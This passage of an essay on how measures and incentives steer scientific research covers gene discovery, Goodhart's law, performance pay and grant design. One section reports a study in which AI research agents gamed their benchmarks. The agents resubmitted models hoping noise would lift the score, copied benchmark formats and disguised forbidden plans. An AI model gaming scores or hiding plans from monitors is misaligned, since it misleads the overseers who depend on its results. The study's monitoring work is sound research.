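To see whether the same thing happens in science, the economists studied the search for genes that cause disease. One example is Tangier disease, a rare condition that leaves people with extremely low HDL cholesterol. A 1982 study found a moderate link to the gene APOA1, which attracted further research. Scientists didn't identify the real cause, mutations in the gene ABCA1, until 1999. For Gardner syndrome, which causes growths in the colon, early studies found only weak links. Researchers searched more widely and found the responsible gene, APC, in 1991. The two diseases had a similar number of publications.

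The systematic evidence comes from DisGeNET, a database that scores links between genes and diseases by the strength of the published evidence. Hoelzemann and colleagues classed a gene as low if its score was below the 60th percentile, high if above the 90th, and medium in between. For each disease, they recorded the best gene that researchers had found before 2000. They then compared diseases for which this gene was medium with those for which it was low.

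According to their abstract, diseases with a medium gene were 16 percentage points less likely to have a breakthrough, meaning the discovery of a high gene. The breakthrough also came 2.8 years later on average, according to the introduction. But these figures match an analysis limited to diseases with more than 25 publications. The main analysis, which sets the minimum at ten, gives 10.5 percentage points and 1.7 years. When the researchers included all diseases with more than five publications, the difference in breakthroughs fell to about 4 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant.

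The difference in breakthroughs also loses significance if a gene must be above the 95th percentile to count as high, or if the early period ends in 1995. The scores come from 2020, so they partly reflect research that scientists in 2000 couldn't have known about. With scores from 2015, the difference is about 5 percentage points and only marginally significant.

A disease could also have only a medium gene because it has no high one to find, so the researchers looked separately at diseases for which somebody had found a high gene by 2019. In that group, finding a medium gene early delayed the breakthrough by only 0.7 years, which is statistically indistinguishable from no delay.

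They also used an instrumental variable, something that affects early discoveries but should have no other influence on the outcome. Experiments are cheaper on human genes that have a counterpart in laboratory mice, so scientists tend to study those genes first. More of these genes happen to be medium for some diseases than for others: 7 out of 27 for Tangier disease, but only 2 out of 23 for Gardner syndrome. This method gives much larger effects, with breakthroughs 60 percentage points less likely and delayed by 15.9 years.

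Those larger numbers deserve less weight than the main ones. They come from a comparison with all other diseases, including many for which scientists had already found a high gene before 2000. The instrument may also be directly connected to the outcome, since a disease with more medium genes among its candidates could have fewer high ones.

The study makes a good case that early finds concentrate research, but a weaker one that this delays breakthroughs. After scientists discovered a disease's first medium gene, the number of new genes per paper fell by 24% of its average level, with no sign of a decline beforehand. Some narrowing is sensible after a promising result, so the drop doesn't by itself show that scientists made a mistake.

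The National Bureau of Economic Research circulates its working papers without peer review. In August 2025, a conference programme still listed *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* as unpublished.

### Crowding that corrects itself

Whether people leave a crowded area depends largely on payoff rivalry, which is how much one searcher's choice of a project lowers what others get from the same project. Suppose again that ten researchers each have one year to spend in the easy or the hard area. If everyone who finds the object gets full credit, crowding doesn't reduce anyone's credit, so all ten choose the easy area. If only the first finder gets credit, a crowd lowers each member's chance of getting any.

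| Who gets credit | Researchers in the easy / hard area | Chance that the group succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who finds the object | 10 / 0 | 30% |
| Only the first to find it | 5 / 5 | 55% |
| Best allocation for the group | 3 / 7 | 59% |

Rivalry thus recovers most of what crowding would lose, without anyone having to care about the group.

In the Hoelzemann model, rivalry means only a limited number of people can profit from a project. In the example with five searchers, if three can share the medium project, the other two must look elsewhere, and together they have a 36% chance of finding a high project in the first period. If only one can have the medium project, four look elsewhere and the chance rises to 59%.

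The experiment found a similar pattern. When up to three players could profit from a mountain, seeing a ruby lowered the chance of finding a diamond by about 24 percentage points instead of 56. When only one player could profit, seeing a ruby made no difference. Each of these results comes from only 120 rounds, and the first is marginally significant.

The evidence from disease research is weaker still and doesn't establish that competition helped. Among diseases with the fewest scientists, an early medium gene lowered the chance of a breakthrough by about 17 percentage points. Among those with the most, the estimated reduction was 4 points, but the uncertainty ranges from a 35-point reduction to a 26-point increase. The estimated delays were almost the same, at 2.5 and 2.3 years.

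Rivalry in science seems to be only moderate. Hoelzemann and colleagues cite a study by Hill and Stein in which projects that reached a finding second still got about 79% as many citations as comparable projects that got there first. A researcher who joins a popular topic late therefore loses little credit, even when the work adds little to what others have done, so this kind of crowding can persist.

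### When competition causes the crowding

Other economists blame competition for sending researchers to the wrong places. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) describes a mechanism that explains why five researchers in the easy area are still too many. The fifth has a 5.5% chance of being first but raises the group's chance of success by only 1.6 percentage points, because most of that 5.5% comes at the expense of the other four. A sixth researcher in the hard area would raise the group's chance by 4.0 points.

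Researchers in the model keep entering an area until the average reward per person is the same everywhere. The best allocation would instead equalise the value that one more researcher adds in each area. As a result, too many people work on the problems with the highest return for their effort, including easy ones. For one plausible distribution of values, the best allocation would be worth up to about 20% more than the one competition produces.

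Competition also makes people hurry. In the paper's example, two researchers have two periods to work on two problems, worth 3 and 1. In each period, a researcher working alone on a problem has a 3/8 chance of solving it, while two working on the same problem have a 1/2 chance between them. The total expected value is 2.55 if they start on different problems and 2.50 if both start on the more valuable one. But if one researcher starts on the more valuable problem, the other's expected value is 1.25 from joining and only 0.90 from starting on the less valuable one. Neither researcher counts the benefit to the other of leaving a good problem for later.

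The loss in this example is small, but Hopenhayn and Squintani calculate that such effects can become far more important when researchers keep moving between problems. Patents don't solve this, because they reward people for solutions without giving anyone a right to the unsolved problem. Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest subsidising work on less profitable or less feasible problems.

Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, identify two mistakes. Firms race to make easy but less valuable discoveries, and they also work on difficult inventions from which they can keep a larger share of the value to society. Competition can therefore draw research towards easier projects or away from them, and helping firms keep more of the value of their inventions would not necessarily improve their choices.

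To correct these mistakes, a policy has to take account of inventions that firms could have made but didn't. Patents and prizes don't do this, so they can fail to improve the direction of research even if they produce the right amount of it. According to an earlier abstract, posted by Marginal Revolution (2017), such policies may do more harm than leaving firms alone.

These two models differ because they make different assumptions about crowding. Hopenhayn and Squintani note that in Bryan and Lemus's model, researchers can switch projects freely and never duplicate one another's work. The best plan is then to put everyone on the most valuable project and move on together after solving it. That crowd would be too large if researchers duplicated one another's work, but without duplication it is efficient, and the mistake is to leave for an easier project.

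These results conflict with the Hoelzemann model less than they seem to. Hoelzemann and colleagues compare more rivalry with less, while Hopenhayn and Squintani compare a competitive market with the best possible allocation. Both can be right. In the example with ten researchers, rivalry reduces the number in the easy area from ten to five, but the best number is three. The sources of the error also differ. In the Hoelzemann model, explorers receive nothing for the useful information they give others, whereas in the competitive models, a researcher who joins a race takes some of the others' expected reward.

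More competition can also change which projects people attempt. Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2020), in *Crises and the Direction of Innovation*, argue that high rewards in a crisis attract more innovators, who then shift towards less promising inventions that they can finish sooner. Their case study was the development of vaccines and treatments for Covid-19. Rivalry therefore works best as a remedy when people respond to a crowd by trying something different. If they instead choose whatever they can finish first, rivalry can lead more of them to search where it is easiest.

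All of this assumes that a find's value to the searcher roughly reflects its value to society. In *Distorted Innovation*, Acemoglu studies cases where it doesn't, such as when some products earn higher markups or have side effects on other people. Research can then go in the wrong direction even if no area is crowded.

### The genes that few people study

Human genetics is a clear example of concentrated research. Gates and colleagues, cited in the Hoelzemann paper, found that 1% of genes receive 22% of all publications about genes. On average, a gene in that 1% gets about 28 times as many papers as a gene outside it.

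Some concentration is justified because genes differ in importance. In the basic search model, however, even large differences in promise justify only modest differences in effort. If two areas both have a detection rate of 0.5, one that is ten times as promising as the other should receive 4.6 more researcher-years, and one that is a hundred times as promising should receive only 9.2 more. A well-studied gene can justify much more extra effort than this if there is evidence that each discovery about it leads to others.

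*Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues, 2018) found that a small set of chemical, physical and biological properties largely explains how much attention a gene gets. Together with what scientists knew about related genes in model organisms such as mice, these properties accurately predicted how many papers a gene would have and when the first would appear. They also predicted the gene's funding from the US National Institutes of Health. We would expect this pattern if scientists favour genes that are convenient to study. But the same properties might also be related to a gene's importance, so good predictions alone don't show that attention is misallocated.

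A comparison of genes active mainly in the brain provides more direct evidence. According to *Functionally Enigmatic Genes* (2014), scientists still knew almost nothing about nearly a sixth of these genes after two decades of systematic research. The neglected genes did not differ prominently from the well-studied ones in how specific their activity was to the brain, how it related to the activity of other genes, or how well evolution had preserved them. The paper suggests that early discoveries and scientific momentum explain the gap, but acknowledges that the well-studied genes may have important qualities that nobody has measured yet.

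Hoelzemann and colleagues recommend "floodlights", projects such as the Human Genome Project that collect data on the whole search space instead of a few promising places. This should help if scientists avoid neglected genes because they know nothing about them. But *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline between genome-wide assays* (2024) finds that much of the neglect begins after the data are collected. Experiments that measure many genes at once often flag understudied ones. Scientists then shift to familiar genes when they summarise and write up the results, and later studies keep the same focus.

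Covid-19 research showed a similar pattern in its first year. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* (2020) reports that scientists had mostly ignored genes flagged by genome-wide studies of the disease unless those genes had received more attention than others before the pandemic. It was not yet clear how important the ignored genes were, and follow-up studies may have been under way. Still, the data were available and most researchers hadn't acted on them, much as had happened with the candidate genes for depression. Broad searches such as genome-wide studies may therefore do little to relieve crowding unless researchers also have a reason to follow up on the results.

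## What if researchers are rewarded for progress that can be measured?

The people who give researchers jobs and grants often can't tell for years what a discovery is worth, but they can count results, such as papers, benchmark scores or announced finds. If results come faster where they are worth less, researchers have a reason to search there even if they know the object is probably somewhere else.

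Suppose that in the two-area example a find in the hard area is worth 5, and the easy area also yields 0.2 false finds a year, which outsiders mistake for real ones.

| In the first researcher-year | Easy area | Hard area |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.3 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.15 | 0.7 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.35 |
| Visible results | 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.35 | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 |

A year in the hard area is worth more than twice as much as a year in the easy area but produces a fifth as many visible results. The contrast grows with time. After ten years in the easy area, a researcher has announced an average of 2.3 results, 2 of them false, with a true value of 0.3. Ten years in the hard area yield an average of 0.44 results, with a true value of 2.2.

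If a share w of a researcher's pay depends on true value and the rest on visible results, the hard area pays better when

0.35·w + 0.07·(1 − w) > 0.15·w + 0.35·(1 − w)

which requires w to be more than 58%. But nobody can pay for true value that nobody can measure, so in practice w mostly reflects how much the researcher cares about the goal. Someone who cares about it fully and also gets a bonus for every visible result will stay in the hard area until the bonus exceeds about 0.71, or 71% of what a real find in the easy area is worth.

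### Four ways a measure can fail

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone relies on them for control. Goodhart's law now usually means that a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once people or systems are rewarded for doing well on the measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

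The simplest form is regressional. If a measure equals the goal plus random noise, the highest scores tend to be ones that the noise has raised. When the noise in grant reviewers' scores varies as much as the quality of the proposals, a proposal that scores ten points above average can be expected to be only five points better than average, though choosing it is still sensible. Every imperfect measure has this problem, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest form to beat, because Bayes' theorem shows how far to discount a high score.

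In the extremal variant, a relationship that holds in the ordinary range no longer holds beyond it. Among scientists who write one to five papers a year, those who write more may well be getting more done. Someone who publishes seventy a year is probably doing something different, such as signing other people's work. Manheim and Garrabrant attribute such failures either to an oversimplified model of the relationship or to a real change at the extremes. A wind gauge, for example, may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for.

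Causal failures occur when someone raises a measure without changing what made it informative. Careful authors may cite more literature, but a journal that required at least forty references would get longer lists without making authors more careful. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a similar possibility for language models. If informative answers also tend to be longer, a model trained to predict quality may learn to give longer answers higher scores, and optimising for those scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

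Finally, people with aims of their own can exploit a measure, which Manheim and Garrabrant call the adversarial variant. A scientist has an h-index of 10 if ten of their papers have at least ten citations each. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) describes how a group of researchers tested this index by writing six fake papers under an invented name that cited the group's own work extensively. Once Google had indexed the papers, the researchers' h-indices on Google Scholar rose dramatically. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "cobra effect" for cases where the reward itself creates the motive. The name comes from a supposed bounty in colonial India that led people to breed cobras and kill them for the money.

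El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on how common the measure's very large errors are (the tail of the error distribution).

Suppose a committee scores 1,000 papers. The scores match the papers' true quality, except that ten papers contain an unnoticed mistake that raises their scores by ten standard deviations. If the committee rewards the top 100, it picks those ten and the 90 best of the others, and the average quality of the 100 is 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. If it rewards only the top ten, it picks the ten mistaken papers, which are no better than average. A score that is good enough to weed out weak papers may therefore be a bad way to award a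 prize.

### When a fixed salary works better

Performance pay makes people work harder, yet many employers pay a fixed wage even when they could measure output. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, argue that they do so because most jobs involve several tasks, and rewarding one draws attention away from the rest. Their leading example is the proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills on the test.

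In the model, a worker divides time between a task the employer can measure and one the employer can't. How burdensome the worker finds the job depends only on the total time, and the worker is happy to work up to a certain number of hours without a bonus. The employer gets nothing of value if the worker completely neglects the unmeasured task.

Under these assumptions the best bonus is zero. Any positive bonus pays only for time spent on the measured task, so the worker spends all their time on it and the employer gets nothing. Without a bonus, the worker has no reason to prefer either task and is willing to divide the time as the employer asks. This result holds even for a worker who doesn't mind risk, although economists usually explain weak incentives by workers' dislike of risk.

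A more general version of the model allows for intermediate cases. If the worker doesn't mind risk, the best reward per unit of measured effort is

B₁ − B₂·s

where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of one more unit of measured and unmeasured effort, and s is how much unmeasured effort each extra unit of measured effort displaces. With the first-year values from the two-area example, this is 0.15 − 0.35·s. If each year in the easy area displaces a year in the hard one, the result is −0.20, so the funder would ideally fine people for visible results. Since they could avoid the fine by keeping quiet, the best feasible reward is zero.

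A positive reward is worthwhile only if a year in the easy area takes less than 0.43 years away from work in the hard one, for example because the researcher would otherwise have been idle for part of that year. If work in the easy area reduces the effort needed in the hard one, s is negative and the reward should be higher than B₁. The physicist who defends building tools under the streetlight describes such a case.

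The model assumes that people on a fixed salary will divide their time as the funder wishes, which is doubtful in research. Many scientists care about their problems, but the model requires that they have no preference between the tasks. Someone who slightly prefers quick results will choose the easy area even without a bonus, and a funder who can't measure work in the hard area may not notice.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend dividing jobs so that one person does the tasks that are easiest to measure and another does the rest. The employer can then pay the first person for results without distracting the second. A research institute could pay a replication team for each study it completes and give people working on new theories a fixed salary. This works less well if both groups later compete for the same promotions and the committee counts papers.

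### Rewards also decide who stays

Even researchers who care nothing for money or status need jobs, so rewarding visible results can shift a field toward easier areas without anyone responding to an incentive or changing their mind. Suppose 100 researchers choose their areas purely by conviction, with 50 in an easy area and 50 in a hard one, each working on a separate problem. After five years, their university keeps only those with at least one visible result. The chance of having one is 73% in the easy area but only 28% in the hard one, so the hard area's share of researchers falls from 50% to 27%. If those who remain train successors who work as they do, and the university applies the same rule twice more, the share falls to 12% and then to 5%. John Wentworth tells a story with a similar logic about two newcomers to alignment research.

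Persuading researchers to care more about the goal therefore has limited use. It could lift them above the 58% threshold, but it would also send more of them into the area where they are likely to lose their jobs.

Smaldino and McElreath simulated this kind of selection for research methods. Their model has 100 laboratories, all of them honest. One hypothesis in ten is true, and a laboratory detects a true one 80% of the time. Laboratories differ in effort, e, on a scale from 1 to 100. More effort reduces false positives but takes time:

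false-positive rate = 0.8 / (1 + 0.2·e)

chance of starting a study in each period = 1 − 0.2·log₁₀(e)

If journals accept every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones, a laboratory that studies only new hypotheses would have the following output.

| Effort | False-positive rate | Real finds per 100 periods | False finds per 100 periods | Share of finds that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
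| 75 (starting value) | 5% | 5.0 | 2.8 | 36% |
| 15 | 20% | 6.1 | 13.8 | 69% |
| 1 | 67% | 8.0 | 60.0 | 88% |

The most careless laboratory publishes almost nine times as much as the careful one. It also makes more real discoveries, because it runs more studies, but nobody can tell the real discoveries from the 60 false ones.

In every period, the simulation picks ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest of them. It then picks ten more, and the one with the most credit from publications founds a new laboratory, which inherits its founder's methods with occasional small changes. Over a million periods, effort fell towards the minimum and false discoveries increased.

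Replication slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Smaldino and McElreath set the original laboratory's penalty for a failed replication at 100 times its reward for the paper, yet effort still fell to its minimum even when half of all studies were replications. In a simpler version of the model, enough replication let careful laboratories do better on average, but some careless ones escaped detection by luck and outperformed everybody. New laboratories descend from the top performers, so careless methods still spread.

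In *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the simulation from its written description and confirmed the main result. They also found a programming error that had kept laboratories from using their own replication rates. In the corrected version, replication became almost universal for a time, because journals always accepted replications. But the replications were careless, and once effort had fallen far enough, careless new research brought greater rewards than replication. Kohrt and colleagues doubt that an ordinary review of the code would have caught the error.

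Evidence from actual science supports this less strongly than the simulation does. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, published between 1960 and 2011. On average, studies had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and power did not improve over time despite repeated appeals. This suggests that poor methods survive criticism, but it doesn't show that they are spreading, as the model predicts. It also can't show whether the cause is selection or researchers knowingly cutting corners. Smaldino and McElreath think both probably contribute.

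The result also depends on how laboratories choose hypotheses. *The natural selection of good science* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2020) models laboratories that use theory to choose between two sets of hypotheses, one more likely to be true than the other. In this model, high effort evolves again, even without replication. Selection by publication count is therefore most dangerous in fields where theory gives little guidance about what to test, as with the candidate genes for depression.

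### Cancer drugs that take too long to test

Drug companies pursue profits instead of publications, but they too can favour projects with quick results. Budish, Roin and Williams studied this in cancer research in *Do firms underinvest in long-term research?* (2015). To show that a drug prolongs life, a company has to follow patients until the treated group has clearly outlived the others. This happens fairly soon with late-stage cancer, but trials of drugs for early-stage cancer, or of ways to prevent cancer, take much longer.

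Companies generally apply for a patent before trials begin, so longer trials leave less time to sell the drug without competition. If a patent lasts 20 years from the start of a trial, a 4-year trial leaves 16 years of protected sales, while a 14-year trial leaves 6. Budish and colleagues say this fixed term is one possible cause of underinvestment. The other is short-termism, in which companies give too little weight to distant profits.

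Budish and colleagues assembled new data on cancer research and compared groups of patients whose treatments take different lengths of time to reach the market. Companies invested less in drugs for the groups with longer delays. Trial length might not be the only reason, since late-stage cancer may seem more urgent or offer better scientific opportunities. They nevertheless conclude from several kinds of evidence that private investment is distorted away from long projects, and that the value of the life-years at stake appears large. Any such estimate depends on how well drugs that nobody developed would have worked.

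The remedies they analyse include subsidies, changes to patents, and letting companies use surrogate endpoints. These endpoints are measures, such as tumour shrinkage, that stand in for survival and are available sooner. In this case, a proxy could draw research towards the neglected area by showing progress there earlier.

Surrogates that track survival are hard to find. According to *Drugs, cancer and end-of-life care*, regulators in the United States and the European Union have since the mid-1990s accepted some surrogates that don't reliably predict whether patients will do better. *Randomized Controlled Trials in Lung, Gastrointestinal, and Breast Cancers* found that only a third of trials used overall survival as a primary endpoint. Two thirds of the trials involved palliative treatment, so most still concerned late-stage patients despite the widespread use of surrogates.

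Surrogates may also give companies more room to present their drugs favourably. *The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials* compared drug trials from 2013 to 2015 by who paid for them. Funding source made no difference to the results on outcomes that matter directly to patients. On surrogate endpoints, the odds ratio for a favourable outcome was 4.10 in trials with commercial funding and 1.66 in those with non-profit funding. Companies may have picked surrogates on which their drugs looked good, but they may also have tested different drugs from those in the non-profit trials.

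### Automated researchers and the problems they can score

AI agents that do research need a measure even more than people do, because they can try hundreds of ideas and someone has to decide which ones worked. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, describes agents that looked for ways to train misbehaviour out of language models. Chen and colleagues chose this task partly because public benchmarks can score it, which avoids relying on fallible human judgement of what works, and partly because researchers' time was the bottleneck.

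For each of ten alignment failures, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and applied it to a small open model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks, and the agent tried again. For each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the gap between the model's original performance and a perfect score the method had closed. The final score was the geometric mean of these results, so a method had to improve performance on every benchmark to score above zero.

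| Failure | What the model does wrong | Share of the gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group influence what it writes | 60% |
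| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to the user's opinion | 26% |

To guard against Goodhart's law, Chen and colleagues kept one further benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents. The top method beat the untrained model on all ten, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The methods also did better on almost all tests with Petri, an automated audit in which another model invents new situations and grades the behaviour. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the results did not generalise, so using several different measures at once seems to have prevented much of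 the usual damage.

The agents still found some of the weaknesses that Manheim and Garrabrant describe. Monitoring flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 of them, the agent had submitted the same model again in case noise raised its score. Others copied the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan. Only resubmission ever worked, and none of the 39 became a reported method.

The best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced human researchers on the seven failures for which the researchers had proposed ideas. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and each winning method was the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat this as a direct comparison.

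The claim that the methods largely preserved the models' general abilities is weaker than it sounds. Scores on a test of following precise instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These methods passed the check because it had too few questions to reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the trained model scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 optimised the Petri score directly in this experiment, so the score is less independent evidence than in the main study.

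Chen and colleagues note that their benchmarks and audits are proxies for misbehaviour in real use, and that they did not check whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks. They add that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, where errors in an automated safety assessment could go unnoticed. Unknown or rare failures may have no benchmark to optimise. Some failures may appear only when an agent works for days, which would make testing for them slow, and Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability.

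Choosing a task that benchmarks can score was reasonable for a first test of automated researchers. The agents also cost about $4 an hour, while the project paid people $150, so the agents could quickly exhaust the easy area. If they raised the detection rate there from 0.5 to 5 in the two-area example, with hard finds worth 5, the hard area would become the better place to search after three and a half months. This is a good reason to have agents do the measurable work and people do the rest, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend. Funders would misdirect research if they instead took the agents' rapid progress as a reason to move people to problems with benchmarks.

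### What would replace the measures?

A university that stops counting papers still has to choose whom to hire. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument for a fixed wage doesn't help with this, because it concerns a worker who already has the job. Smaldino and McElreath explain that committees use publication counts partly because their busy members lack the time to judge the quality of someone's work. Without counts, committees may rely on famous names or a persuasive presentation.

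These are also proxies, and they are not obviously better. Smaldino and McElreath cite evidence that a small number of elite universities supply most new tenure-track professors, and that studies in prestigious journals have no more statistical power than studies in other journals. They also report that the words "innovative", "groundbreaking" and "novel" became at least 25 times more frequent in biomedical abstracts between 1974 and 2014, which suggests that scientists know the value of persuasion.

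Choosing researchers by prestige can still do less harm than choosing them by a misleading count. In the example with 100 researchers, a committee that chose by something unrelated to their work would give half of the posts to people in the hard area, while one that counted visible results would give them only 27%. If prestige itself comes from visible results, replacing the count with prestige changes little.

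The committee could instead use a better measure, testing every find and counting only the real ones. The chance of having a real find after five years is about 28% in both areas, so selection would no longer favour the easy one. After ten years the hard area is ahead, by 44% to 30%, which is one argument for funding with longer horizons. Testing also weakens the incentive to choose the easy area, because researchers will choose the hard one when true value makes up more than 29% of their pay, instead of 58%. The conflict disappears if the count also reflects how important each find is.

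Measurement is therefore easiest to defend where the main danger is false findings and somebody can test them. Comparing autoencoders with a linear probe did more to reveal their weakness than debating how meaningful their features looked. Such a test stays useful longer if nobody is rewarded for doing well on it, as with the benchmarks that Chen and colleagues hid from their agents.

The case against rewarding measurable progress is strongest when unmeasured work is essential and the same people have to do both measured and unmeasured work. Testing findings more rigorously doesn't help a researcher who has spent five years on an important problem and has nothing to test yet. To judge whether that researcher deserves another five years, a funder has to rely on people who understand the problem well enough to assess the attempt, even though reputation and a good argument may sway their judgement.

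## How can a researcher or funder tell whether a condition holds?

Researchers and funders can ask questions whose answers depend on whether a condition holds, even though nobody can look up a field's detection rates or the share of its finds that are false. Each condition needs its own remedy. For example, longer grants do little about false finds, and replication doesn't reduce crowding.

| Condition | Test | Remedy |
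|---|---|---|
| Important problems are the hardest to detect | List the important problems before asking which are tractable | Send a small probe into the hard area |
| False finds pass for progress | Run the method where there is nothing to find | Fix in advance what would count as failure |
| Too many people search one place | Ask what would go undone if this person left | Move people or new money elsewhere |
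| Rewards bend the choice of research | Ask whether the researcher would choose the same project if nobody scored it | Score people later and less often |

### List the problems, then send a probe

Someone who asks straight away which important problems are tractable can easily start from the tractable ones and think of reasons why they matter. A funder can prevent this by asking one group to rank problems by importance and another to estimate how long each would take. Comparing the ranking with the estimates shows whether importance rises steeply enough with difficulty to put the hard problems first. The list also shows which important problems nobody is working on, which are good places for a probe, a small attempt to find out how hard an area is.

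In the two-area example, suppose the hard area's detection rate is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.4. The average is 0.21, so the first researcher-year there yields 0.7 × 0.21 = 0.147, just below the easy area's 0.15. A searcher who goes by the average will therefore choose the easy area. A probe that reveals the hard area's actual rate allows a better choice.

| Hard area's detection rate | Yield of the hard area | Better area | Yield of the better area |
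|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.014 | Easy | 0.15 |
| 0.4 | 0.28 | Hard | 0.28 |
| Unknown | 0.147 on average | Easy | 0.15 |

The expected yield with the probe is the average of 0.15 and 0.28, which is 0.215, or 43% more than without it. If neither area runs out of things to find, the searcher gains this much every year, and the probe is worth up to 30% of the whole budget.

When a searcher is looking for a single object and can divide ten years between the areas, the same probe raises the chance of success only from 61.7% to 61.9%, because the searcher should spend about five or six years in the hard area whatever the rate turns out to be. For someone who has to commit to one area for all ten years, the probe raises the chance from 41% to 49%. Probes are therefore most useful to people who can't easily divide their effort, such as a doctoral student choosing a subject.

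A real probe also provides less information than the exact rate would. If a year of searching finds nothing, detection may be slow or the object may not be there. A researcher can avoid this ambiguity by looking for something known to be in the hard area, such as a target planted by a colleague. A one-year search would find it 33% of the time at the high rate and 2% at the low one. This would raise the expected yield to 0.170, which is about a third of the improvement that knowing the exact rate would bring. A three-year search would raise it to 0.191.

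The US National Science Foundation once ran a programme of small, fast grants for exploratory research. According to the newsletter of the Good Science Project, an evaluation found that one in ten of these grants led to transformative results and that programme officers underused them. When the foundation replaced the programme in 2009, its director urged officers to spend up to 5% of their budgets on the successors. Showing that small grants work better would require comparing the one-in-ten rate with the rate for ordinary grants.

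When advisers disagree about where the object probably is, search planners often average their estimates and make one plan from the result. Hong shows that making a plan from each estimate and then combining the plans can give a better true chance of detection. A funder could do something similar by giving each adviser a share of the budget, although Hong proves only that combining plans can work better, not that it usually does.

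### Search where there is nothing to find

A negative control tests the method on a case where researchers know there is nothing to find. Suppose a method reports an effect in 30 of 100 real datasets and in 20 of 100 scrambled ones, which serve as negative controls. If it detects 80% of real effects, about 17 of the real datasets contain one. The method detects about 13 of these, so the other 17 of its 30 reports, more than half, are false.

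The empty case must resemble the real one in everything except the thing sought. Tests on randomly initialised networks revealed the weakness of the autoencoder scores, but tests on pure noise would not have. Researchers also need to test enough empty cases. If they find nothing in twenty, the false-positive rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

A control is of little use if researchers can explain away the result. When there is nothing to find, a researcher who analyses the same data in five independent ways, each with a false-positive rate of 5%, still has a 23% chance of at least one positive result. Defenders of the candidate genes for depression could answer each failed test with a narrower claim that nobody had tested. If they had promised in 2003 to drop the original claim unless it held up in a sample of a given size, they could still have proposed the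 narrower claim, but only as a new hypothesis.

More time or money doesn't seem to be a substitute. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, asked a representative sample of American professors how a hypothetical grant would change their work, and randomly varied its size and length. Neither size nor length had a detectable effect on whether the professors would focus more on accuracy or reliability.

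### Ask what would go undone

Suppose ten researchers each spend a year searching the easy area and together have a 30% chance of success. Each could claim credit for about 3 percentage points of that chance, but if one of them left, it would fall by only 0.13 points. A first year of searching in the hard area would add 6.7 points.

Funders can ask the people they support. Fast Grants, which quickly awarded money for Covid-19 research, surveyed its recipients. According to Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021), 64% said the work wouldn't have happened without the grant, and 32% said the grant had sped it up by a few months. One funded project, Yale University's SalivaDirect spit test, hadn't been able to get timely funding from Yale's own School of Public Health. These answers suggest that much of the money went where it was needed. However, recipients have a reason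 to tell a funder that its money was decisive, and they may not know whether somebody else would have done similar work.

A lottery provides a better answer, because the losers show what happens without the grant. In 2013 the Health Research Council of New Zealand began drawing lots among applicants who had passed peer review. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers and received 1.06 times as many citations. The uncertainty is large, with an interval for papers from a third fewer to 39% more. These counts also don't measure whether the winners chose different problems.

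### Ask what researchers would do if nobody scored it

*Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) reports that 78% of the Fast Grants recipients who were asked said they would change their research significantly if they didn't have to satisfy funders. Some said they would be more ambitious, change topics or test hypotheses that others consider unlikely.

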